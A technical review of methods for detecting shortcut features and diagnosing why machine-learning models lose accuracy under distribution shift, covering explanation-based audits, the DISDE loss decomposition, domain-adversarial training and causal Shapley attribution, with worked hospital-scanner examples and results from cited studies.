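Only the group that received a warning and saw concept activations rejected the flawed model. The researchers take this as evidence that the methods are ineffective, but the explanations had some effect. People who saw only predictions and received no warning rated both models 4, while those who saw heat maps or concept activations rated the flawed model a point lower than the clean one. Training point ranking made people more doubtful of both models, so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

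### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They also criticised the similarity measure, because in a toy example heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on it, while perfect heat maps scored 1.

They proposed replacing the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell flawed networks from clean ones by their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy on these is the score, and guessing gives 50%.

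On one set of shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of the heat maps when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole picture. On the other set, it was right for at least 98% with all three artefacts. It did almost as well on this second set when the pictures neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class linked with it, where a person would see nothing wrong. Classifiers that used influential training pictures or concepts also did better than chance, but concepts usually gave the lowest accuracy.

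This is good evidence that a planted shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use those traces to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier needed examples from dozens of networks in which the researchers had planted the same artefact. A developer who could make such networks would already know what to look for and could test for it directly. A classifier that recognised shortcuts it had not seen in training would be more useful.

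It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues say the clean networks were trained on a clean dataset, but also that they learned to ignore the artefact. If the training data for the clean networks never contained the artefact, the classifier may have learned to recognise networks trained with the artefact, whether or not they relied on it. In the watermark experiment, most attributions depended more on whether a network had been trained with the logo than on whether the logo had been informative.

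### From a heat map to a test

Attributions can still suggest where to look. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted collections of heat maps into groups with similar patterns, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. For the Fisher vector classifier, it divided the horse pictures into four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

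For the neural network, the procedure found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through the maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so they had filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the maps in one group highlighted. When the researchers filled the space differently, the network's output changed markedly. This is a real success for attributions, because nobody had planted or suspected the shortcut, but a single case doesn't show how many such groups would be false leads.

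In both cases, the convincing evidence came from changing the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also used such changes, rather than explanations, to decide which networks were flawed, and the marker swap in the COVID-19 study was the same kind of test. Once a developer suspects a particular feature, adding or removing it in many pictures tests that suspicion more directly than another heat map would.

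Such an edit shows that a model uses a feature, but not that the feature is a shortcut. Changing the recorded weight of the baker's bowl changes the flour prediction, even though that weight isn't a shortcut. The developer also needs to check whether the feature is associated with the outcome in the training data, and how well the model performs when that association is gone. For the logo, that means counting how many dogs and cats have it, then testing the network on pictures where it is equally common on both. Networks trained with the logo mostly on dogs did much worse on that test. Networks trained with it on half the pictures of each animal did not, although the logo stood out in the heat maps of both groups.

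## Did the inputs change, or their relation to the outcome?

When a model does worse in a new environment, its developer often has no particular feature to suspect. But with some outcomes from the new environment, the developer can compare cases from the two environments and find out what kind of change caused the drop in performance, which helps in choosing a repair.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) proposed a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It divides a model's loss of accuracy among three causes: familiar cases that are harder than average, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and unfamiliar cases.

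### Splitting a loss into three parts

To find out whether the relation has changed, one would compare the model's errors on the same kinds of patient at both hospitals. That is only possible for kinds of patient that both hospitals have. Cai and colleagues therefore construct an artificial population, the *shared distribution* S, from inputs that are common in both environments. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and the target, its frequency in the shared distribution is

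s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

An input that never occurs in one of the environments gets a frequency of zero.

Write R_P(x) for the model's average error on source cases with input x, and R_Q(x) for its average error on target cases with the same input. E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over the inputs of the source, the shared distribution and the target. The increase in error from source to target is then

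E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] =

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) *(harder familiar cases)*

\+ E_S[R_Q − R_P] *(changed relation)*

\+ (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]) *(unfamiliar cases)*.

The first term changes the mix of cases but keeps the source's error rates. The second changes the error rates on a fixed mix, so it measures how much concept shift worsens performance. The third moves from the shared mix to the target's mix, and it is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

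In the scanner example, the rule "portable scanner means disease" was wrong for 22% of patients at the original hospital and for 54% after change B, when staff began to use portable scanners for nearly everyone. Portable scans made up 50% of the original hospital's scans, 90% of those taken after change B, and 79% of the shared distribution.

| Error rates from | Mix of scans from | Average error | Change |
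|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | Original hospital | 22.0% | |
| Original hospital | Shared distribution | 24.9% | +2.9 |
| Hospital after change B | Shared distribution | 52.9% | +28.0 |
| Hospital after change B | Hospital after change B | 54.0% | +1.1 |

The changed relation accounts for 28 of the 32 points.

The decomposition can also show a loss that doesn't appear in the overall score. After change A, when intensive care shrank, the rule's accuracy rose from 78% to 81%. The changed relation between inputs and outcome added 4.1 points of error, but the new mix of scans removed 7.3.

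Real data have too many combinations of inputs to count like this, so Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the two datasets are equally large, each case is weighted by the probability that it came from the other dataset. For example, a portable scan has a 64% chance of coming from the hospital after change B, and any other scan has a 17% chance. Each portable scan from the original hospital therefore gets a weight of 0.64, and each other scan gets 0.17. For the new hospital, the weights are 0.36 and 0.83. After weighting, portable scans make up 79% of the total at both hospitals. The two middle rows of the table show the weighted average error for each hospital.

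These weights never exceed 1. Importance weighting that matches the source to the target itself is less stable, because a source case that the classifier gives a 99% probability of coming from the target counts 99 times as much as one it gives a 50% probability. A few unusual cases can then dominate the result.

### Diagnosing a missing variable

Cai and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of loss, using two different models for one of them. The table gives the three terms in percentage points.

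| Source and target | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment: only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment: too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images: old to recent, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
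| Satellite images: old to recent, environment hidden | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the first case, a model learned from census data to predict whether people in West Virginia have a job. It was right for 70% of people there but 61% in Maryland. The change in how the inputs relate to the outcome accounts for about three-quarters of this drop in accuracy, with a standard error of roughly one point. So people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states.

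Reweighting the West Virginians to resemble Marylanders would therefore do little to improve predictions in Maryland. Cai and colleagues suggest either collecting enough outcomes in Maryland to train a new model, or finding a variable that makes the relation similar in both states. The second is often cheaper. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so a model without education learns a relation averaged over West Virginia's mix of education levels. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

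Education is a hidden confounder here if it also influences one of the recorded inputs, such as whether someone is married. The repair is to record it, like recording who is in intensive care in the scanner example. But the researchers knew which variable to restore because they had left education out on purpose. A developer with only the decomposition would have a reason to look for a missing variable but wouldn't know which one it was.

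The rise to 70% also doesn't by itself show that education explained the shift, because a useful new input can improve predictions in both states and leave the gap between them as wide as before. A better test is whether adding education closes the gap.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported such a test in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, with a variable they had not removed themselves. They trained a model on data from Californians to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and the changed relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for 89% of the drop.

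The researchers trained one model on each place's data, with both datasets weighted towards the shared distribution. To find where the relation had changed, they fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. The tree identified people with a college education in fields such as management, finance, law and teaching. The researchers guessed that language mattered in these jobs, so they added a census variable for how well people speak English. Accuracy hardly changed in California, at 81.8%, but rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico, reducing the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1.

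This is better evidence of a repaired shift than the education example, but it doesn't prove that language barriers lower incomes in Puerto Rico. The model learned that Californians with poor English earn less. Puerto Ricans might earn less than equally qualified Californians because of the local economy, and the language variable would still correct the predictions by acting as a proxy for living on the island. Adding the variable didn't significantly improve predictions for South Dakota, where the same model also lost about 10 points.

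For five types of model, adding 250 people from the group the tree had found improved predictions for Puerto Rico more than adding 250 people drawn at random from the whole island.

### New data or new weights?

The two age experiments involve no missing variable. In the first, the training data contained nobody over 25, as if collected near a college campus. Nearly all of the 17-point loss falls under unfamiliar cases. Cai and colleagues also found that the domain classifier relied most on age. Training on more data from all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. Reweighting could not have helped, because the training data contained nobody over 25 to give more weight to.

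In the second experiment, young people were merely overrepresented. The researchers reweighted the existing data, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The two results don't show that reweighting works better than new data, because the models started from different training samples.

The researchers advise reweighting when harder familiar cases are the largest term and collecting data when unfamiliar cases are. By that rule, they should have collected new data in the second experiment too, because unfamiliar cases were still the largest term, at 5.15 points against 2.03. They chose reweighting because the term for harder familiar cases had grown since the first experiment and they knew the data contained older people. They concede that the division between the two terms can be somewhat arbitrary. "Unfamiliar" includes inputs that are only less common in training than in the target, and a few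 hundred such cases may be enough to learn from. A developer choosing between the two remedies should therefore count how many relevant cases the training data contain.

The third term can also hide a concept shift. It uses the model's error rates in the target on cases that are rare in the source, so there is little source data to compare them with. If a hospital starts to treat children and the model does badly on them, the method can't show whether children are harder to diagnose everywhere or only at this hospital.

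### Hiding the environment from the model

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are one possible remedy when a domain classifier can tell two environments apart. They learn an internal summary φ(X) of each image that helps predict the outcome but doesn't let the classifier distinguish source from target.

Cai and colleagues examined why this had failed on satellite images labelled by land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets also differ in their mix of world regions. They applied the decomposition to φ(X) instead of the raw image, so the second term measures a change in how the summary relates to land use.

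With ordinary training, almost all of the loss in accuracy came from a changed mix of summaries. DANN reduced the two terms for that change from a combined 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended, but the loss from a changed relation between the summaries and the outcome rose from about zero to 5.3 points. The total loss hardly changed, and DANN was no more accurate than ordinary training on the recent images.

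In the scanner example, making the inputs look alike forces the model to make errors in relating them to the outcome. At the original hospital 45% of patients are ill, and after change A only 17% are. If the summaries look the same at both hospitals, the model must flag the same share of patients at both. Whatever that share is, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 28 percentage points, the difference between the two disease rates.

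The satellite result also means that whether two datasets differ by "covariate shift" or "concept shift" depends on which description of the cases one compares. The same images produced covariate shift under one network and concept shift under another.

### How common is concept shift?

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to tables of census and traffic data. They chose seven settings to illustrate the range.

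| Prediction | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
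| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by changing the mix of ages. Among the natural shifts they studied, covariate shift was prominent only in shifts over time.

Liu and colleagues also report that in 87% of 169 pairs of environments with a loss above 8 points, the changed relation caused more than half of the loss. The basis of this figure is unclear. They also give 169 as the number of all pairs in their seven settings, but one setting had a loss of only 6.4 points, so not all 169 pairs can have had losses above 8. Their introduction also gives the share as 80%, not 87%. Many pairs have the same source state, so they are not independent. Concept shift was evidently common in these data, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

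They attribute this to tables leaving out much of what determines the outcome, such as local economic conditions. They expect less concept shift in images, since people usually label an image by looking at it. That reasoning doesn't cover images labelled by other means, such as the Spanish X-rays, whose COVID-19 labels came from laboratory tests.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) reached a more encouraging result with 680 psychology studies from 65 sites. Correcting for differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain why results varied between sites. But on a standardised scale, the remaining shift was often smaller than the shift in these characteristics. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, because a small change in the relation can reduce a model's accuracy more than a large change in the mix of cases. Unlike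 hospitals and states, the sites were also trying to copy the same experiment.

According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), the two kinds of shift occur together more often than not in medicine, and remedies designed for only one can't deal with the combination. An average over all patients can also hide who is affected. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether either kind of shift causes a large drop in performance in any sizeable subgroup. They trained a neural network on Nebraska's insurance data and applied it to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half the population.

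They then updated the model only for the affected subgroup and only with respect to demographic variables. The AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies DISDE to a neural network pretrained for tabular data, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies it to consumers simulated by language models. In the second paper, a concept shift means that simulated people answer differently from real people with the same characteristics. Reweighting the simulated panel cannot correct this difference.

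### When the environments barely overlap

DISDE has nothing to compare if no input occurs in both environments. X-rays from different hospitals come close to this extreme. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital from the X-ray almost without error, so a domain classifier would find hardly any shared cases.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found the same problem in text. It used importance weighting to correct the confidence of language models grading texts from a new source. In an artificial test designed to suit the method, weighting achieved nearly all of the improvement possible with ideal weights. On natural texts, the domain classifier typically separated old from new perfectly (median AUROC 1.0). After the researchers capped extreme weights, all cases counted almost equally, and the average squared error was 0.362 with or without weighting.

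Two newer measures of concept shift handle missing overlap in opposite ways. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two domain classifiers. One receives only the inputs X, and the other also receives the outcome Y. If the outcome helps to identify the environment E even when the inputs are known, the relation must differ. The measure is

I(E; Y | X) = CE(E | X) − CE(E | X, Y),

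where CE is a classifier's average error in bits. For the scanner it is 0.020 bits after change A and 0.050 bits after change B.

Oda tested ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets with known changes. Only this measure and another estimate of the same quantity always ranked concept shifts above covariate shifts. However, the more the inputs alone reveal about the environment, the less the outcome can add. If the inputs identify the environment perfectly, the measure is zero however much the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Oda therefore treats a low value as inconclusive when the inputs from different environments are easy to tell apart.

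Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual definition of concept shift has no definite value where the inputs don't overlap. They propose pairing each source case with similar target cases, using the pairing that requires the least total movement, and comparing the outcomes within pairs. This measure always has a value, but the value can reflect a change in the inputs instead of a change in their relation to the outcome. Suppose a café has records only from cool days and wants predictions for a heatwave. The method pairs cool days with hot ones, and people buy more cold drinks on hot days, so the measure is above zero even if the relation between temperature and sales hasn't changed. Oda's measure has a different problem without overlap, which is that it can miss a real concept shift.

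### What the outcomes cannot show

All these comparisons need outcomes from the new environment. Without them, a large change in how the inputs relate to the outcome can go undetected. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) swapped the labels in ten datasets and left the inputs untouched, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, a monitor that used only the inputs gave about the same result as when nothing had changed. DISDE needs fewer outcomes than training a new model would, but collecting them may still take years for rare or slow-developing diseases. DISDE also works only for scores that average an error over individual cases, which excludes AUROC because it compares pairs of patients.

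Even with plenty of outcomes, a large second term shows that the relation changed but not why. The cause may be in the database rather than in the world. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. If a fault in the data pipeline records active users as inactive, the users recorded as inactive will start to cancel less often. The records then show a concept shift, although no user's behavior has changed.

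They simulated both situations and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score without new outcomes. When users really became less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When the records were faulty, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

Singh and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. Their tests linked both kinds of shift to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After the researchers corrected this discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup they tested. Retraining the model instead would have adapted it to the inconsistent records.

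The scanner example has the same ambiguity, because the second term is positive after both change A and change B, which need opposite repairs. A developer who suspects that intensive care plays a role can add it to the comparison without retraining the model, since Cai and colleagues allow any recorded variable there. The second term then falls to zero in both cases, because the changes altered how common each combination of ward and scanner is, but not the rule's error rate within each combination. Ward patients without a portable scan grew from 45% to 81% of all patients after change A, and ward patients with one grew from 5% to 45% after change B.

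## Which mechanism or feature caused the loss?

Adding intensive care to the comparison shows that the mix of cases changed, but not why. The hospital may have fewer intensive care patients, or its staff may have started to use the scanners differently. A causal graph can distinguish between these two explanations.

In the scanner example, one arrow runs from intensive care (U) to the scanner (X) and another from intensive care to the disease (Y). The graph turns the frequency of each combination into a product with one factor per variable:

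P(U, X, Y) = P(U) × P(X | U) × P(Y | U).

Each factor is a mechanism that can change while the others stay the same. Change A replaced P(U), the share of patients in intensive care. Change B replaced P(X | U), the staff's policy for choosing a scanner. P(Y | U), the disease rate within each group, stayed the same throughout.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses such products to explain why a quantity like average income differs between two datasets. The method starts with the old mechanisms, replaces them one at a time with the new ones, and records how the quantity changes at each step. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same procedure to a model's accuracy or average error.

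A mechanism can change a great deal without affecting a particular model, so knowing which mechanism changed doesn't always tell us which one caused the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, and then changed how colour depended on the label. Their method attributed the whole loss of accuracy to that change for a network with ordinary training, but almost no loss to it for a network that had learned to ignore colour through training with group DRO.

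### Both changes at once

If the hospital goes through changes A and B together, the accuracy of the rule "portable scanner means disease" falls from 78% to 23.6%. The table also gives the accuracy when only one mechanism is replaced.

| Patients in intensive care | Scanner policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old (50%) | Old | 78.0% |
| New (10%) | Old | 81.2% |
| Old (50%) | New | 46.0% |
| New (10%) | New | 23.6% |

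Changing only the population raises accuracy by 3.2 points, and changing only the scanner policy lowers it by 32. These effects add up to a loss of 28.8 points, but the actual loss is 54.4. The effect of each change depends on which comes first. Accuracy rises by 3.2 points and then falls by 57.6 if the population changes first, but falls by 32 points and then by another 22.4 if the policy does.

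Both research groups deal with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over all orders of joining. Write v(T) for the change in accuracy when only the mechanisms in the set T are new. With n mechanisms, the Shapley value of mechanism j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out j, and |T| is the number of mechanisms in T. The second bracket is what j adds when the mechanisms in T have already changed. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those mechanisms come before j.

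In the example, this is the average of the two orders:

population: ½ × (3.2 − 22.4) = −9.6 points,

scanner policy: ½ × (−32 − 57.6) = −44.8 points.

The values add up to the full loss of 54.4 points, and the disease rate within each group, which did not change, gets zero.

The population change is assigned part of the loss, even though it raises accuracy by itself, because its effect depends on the scanner policy. Under the old policy, the rule is right for 82% of ward patients and 74% of intensive care patients, so having more ward patients raises accuracy. Under the new policy, the rule is right for only 18% of ward patients, so having more of them lowers it. Together, the two changes lower accuracy by 25.6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits this extra loss equally between them.

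There are other reasonable choices besides an equal split. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object that the average includes causally impossible orders. In an online shop where price affects units sold, they would always replace the price mechanism first. The same rule would give the hospital's population +3.2 points and its scanner policy −57.6.

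This objection is not convincing in the hospital case. A patient is assigned to a ward before being scanned, but the hospital can change its scanner policy before or after its population changes. Zhou and colleagues also treat the fixed-order answer as the true one in their simulations, so the results show that the two methods measure different things, not that averaging is wrong.

A manager deciding what to repair needs to know what reversing each change would achieve now. Restoring the old scanner policy would raise accuracy by 57.6 points, and restoring the old population would raise it by 22.4. The Shapley values of 44.8 and 9.6 understate both gains.

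### Age in the intensive-care study

Nobody has data from a hospital with the old population and the new scanner policy. Zhang and colleagues approximate such data by importance weighting with domain classifiers. Under the new policy's weights, each ward patient with a portable scan must count nine times. Only 50 of 1,000 patients at the original hospital are in this group, but they would make up 45% of the weighted total.

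The resulting estimates can be far off. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with two mechanisms, the correct value for one of them was 0.169. The typical error of its estimate was about 0.18 with 1,000 cases, which is larger than the value itself, and about 0.04 with 50,000 cases.

They also tested the method on computer-generated faces, for which they knew which mechanisms had changed. They altered between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how wearing lipstick depends on sex, and checked whether the mechanisms with the largest Shapley values were the altered ones. The average accuracy was 100% for one change and between 72% and 93% for more. But with six of nine altered, random picks would be right two-thirds of the time. The researchers also gave the method the correct graph, which they had used to generate the faces.

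Their main medical test used a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained it on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to patients from four in the South. The graph had six nodes: age, other demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, elective surgery and death. They measured its performance with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks, so a higher score is worse.

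The Brier score rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. A plot showed that the southern patients were much older. The researchers added older patients from the Midwest to the training data and trained a new model, which cut the drop in performance by 36.6%. They assumed that only 250 southern patients were available, so this worked better than retraining on those patients alone or on both regions together.

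The researchers created part of the age difference themselves. Earlier work had found only small losses between these regions, so they made patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to enter the training data. The older patients they "collected" afterwards came from the group they had underrepresented. The study therefore shows that the method can find a known problem, but is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown one.

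It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the patients' age, because the new model was trained on more data as well as on older patients. Adding the same number of patients of all ages instead would have separated the two effects. The two percentages also measure different things. The 29.5% is a share of the old model's extra error, while the 36.6% is the benefit of training a new model.

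### Is it the scanner or the annotator?

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. These models can do worse at a new hospital because the images look different or because the local experts draw the outlines differently. The first problem calls for adjusting the images, and the second calls for experts to agree on how to draw the outlines.

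The data came from 53 patients at four imaging centres, and seven annotators drew the outlines. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on one annotator's outlines and tested them on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 100% when the model's outline and the annotator's match exactly. The table gives the average loss that the method assigned to each mechanism, in percentage points, with its spread.

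| What the researchers changed | Assigned to the outlines | Assigned to the images |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the mechanism that the researchers meant to change received the larger share of the loss. But the spread exceeds the average in all four cells, so the result for a single pair of annotators could easily give the larger share to the wrong mechanism. A new annotator doesn't change the images, so the images' share in the first row should be zero. To explain why it isn't, Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators labelled different cases or changed their habits over time. With so few patients, estimation error is another likely reason.

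The scanners may not account for all of the loss assigned to the images. If the fourth centre treated patients with smaller lesions, its images would differ even with identical scanners. The method estimated values for only two mechanisms, images and outlines, so it would count this difference between patients as a difference between images. Adjusting the scanner settings would then help little.

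### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known and that every variable in it is recorded. They illustrate why the graph matters with a model that predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number. In one world Y causes X, and the average of Y shifts from μ₁ to μ₂:

Y = μ + noise, X = Y + noise.

In the other world X causes Y, and the average of X shifts by the same amount:

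X = μ + noise, Y = X + noise.

All the noise terms have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In both worlds, the model's average squared error rises by

(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²).

If φ = ½ and the average moves from 0 to 2, the rise is 1. The whole rise should be attributed to the mechanism for Y in the first world and to the mechanism for X in the second, so we can't tell which answer is correct from the size of the loss.

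In this case, the two worlds have identical losses but different data. X varies more than Y in the first world and less in the second, and P(Y | X) changes only in the first. A developer who believed that only one mechanism had changed could therefore use the data to work out which way the arrow between X and Y points.

The scanner example is harder. If both changes happen and the hospital has no record of who was in intensive care, the remaining data on scanners and disease fit at least three graphs, each with different Shapley values.

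| Assumed graph | Shapley values (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|
| Intensive care affects both scanner and disease | Share in intensive care −9.6, scanner policy −44.8, disease rate within each group 0 |
| Scanner affects disease | Frequency of portable scans −15.2, disease rate for each type of scanner −39.2 |
| Disease affects scanner | Frequency of disease −12.0, choice of scanner for ill and healthy patients −42.4 |

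The data here are the same for all three graphs, but the correct answer depends on which graph is right. The values in the first row can't be calculated without a record of U. A developer who assumed that the scanner affects the disease would blame most of the loss on a change in the disease, although the disease rates in intensive care and on the wards never changed. Looking for a graph in which only one mechanism changes wouldn't help, because at least two change in each of the three.

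The model doesn't have to use U, because Zhang and colleagues allow variables in the graph that the model never receives. A hospital can therefore use admission records to explain the failure of an X-ray model, provided those records exist. Their intensive-care graph, however, has no node for the reason a patient was admitted, which surely affects both vital signs and the risk of death. If the southern hospitals treated more heart attacks, this could appear in the method's results as a change in the vital signs of patients of a given age, or in the death rate of patients with given vital signs.

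Budhathoki and colleagues' study of income has a similar gap. They compared men and women in American census data from 1994, using a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. They attributed nearly all of the income difference to the mechanism for occupation given education. They explain this partly by the subjects that men and women study, but the data record only the level of education. If the subject affects both occupation and pay, it is a hidden confounder. The result shows that men and women with the same level of education tend to have different occupations, and that this matters for income, but it doesn't show whether the difference begins at university or in the labour market.

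Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't identify the Shapley values unless they identify the graph. Six variables, as in the intensive-care study, allow 3,781,503 different graphs without loops. Expert knowledge rules out most of them, for example because a blood test can't change a patient's age. But in simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that the 2021 method picked the wrong causes when the graph had a missing or incorrect arrow. The method was unreliable even with the correct graph when there were only 30 observations.

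Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a more cautious way to read the values. They would map a company's whole prediction system, from user behavior through data processing to business decisions, and trace a shift back through the map. If they reach a variable whose recorded causes can't explain the change, such as a drop in user activity, they would conclude "cannot determine", because the cause could be a software fault or a hidden confounder. The proposal has not been tested. In their 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues still list a known graph and labelled data from both environments as requirements for this kind of attribution.

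### Methods that need less causal knowledge

The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) only requires the developer to divide the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. It then splits the loss into three parts by replacing the mechanisms in a fixed order: first the baseline variables, then the other inputs given the baseline, and finally the outcome given all inputs. If intensive care is the baseline variable in the scanner example, the method attributes +3.2 points to the population, −57.6 to the scanner and 0 to the disease.

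The method next asks which variables explain the second and third parts. Without a graph, nobody knows what a change in only some of the variables would look like, so the researchers assume a form for it and measure how well it fits. Write Δ for the real change in the error rate among people of a given kind, and Δₛ for the change that would follow if only the variables in the set s were involved. The value of s is

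v(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²].

The explained share is 1 if these variables reproduce the whole pattern of losses and gains across kinds of people, and 0 if they do no better than assuming no change. Shapley values then divide this share among the variables, so they measure how much of the pattern each variable explains rather than how many points of accuracy it accounts for.

Feng and colleagues applied this to a model, trained on patients in general, that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the loss came from a difference in the mix of diagnoses. Nearly every variable differed between the groups, but two stood out: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported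 current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two mattered more.

In a second case, the accuracy of a public health insurance model fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The main cause was a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, as Liu and colleagues had found for these two states. Income explained more of this change than any other variable. The researchers suggest differences in the cost of living as a reason, but different income limits for public insurance would have the same effect.

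These rankings are plausible, but there is little evidence that they lead to better repairs. In a simulation, Feng and colleagues updated a model using only the variables that each method ranked highest. With one variable, their method reached 80% accuracy and four others reached between 75% and 78%. With three variables, all five methods reached 80% or 81%.

A method called SGShift drops the causal graph altogether and looks only for inputs whose link to the outcome has changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the old model f and add a correction:

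g(E[Y | X] in the target) = f(X) + Σⱼ δⱼ × bⱼ(X).

Each bⱼ is a simple function of the inputs, usually tied to one of them. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts a probability to log-odds. Training fits the numbers δⱼ to outcomes from the new environment, with a penalty on their total size that sets most of them to zero. The inputs with nonzero corrections are possible causes of the loss.

Two additions reduce false alarms. The first is a "knockoff" of each input, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no information of its own about the outcome. An input counts as changed only if its correction is clearly larger than its knockoff's. The second is another correction, fitted to apply in both environments, so that errors the old model already made don't look like a shift.

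To test SGShift, Lyu and colleagues took the inputs from three medical datasets and generated artificial outcomes, changing how selected inputs affected the outcome in the target. The table shows how well three methods found these inputs when the old model was a different type from the model that generated the outcomes. AUROC here is the chance that a changed input ranks above an unchanged one. The percentage is the share of changed inputs a method finds when it wrongly flags one in ten unchanged inputs.

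| Dataset | SGShift with both additions | Comparing Shapley values of two models | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | 0.86, 71% | 0.76, 30% | 0.72, 30% |
| COVID-19 hospital admission | 0.95, 84% | 0.77, 46% | 0.71, 33% |
| Hospital costs of the severely ill | 0.95, 91% | 0.76, 51% | 0.67, 38% |

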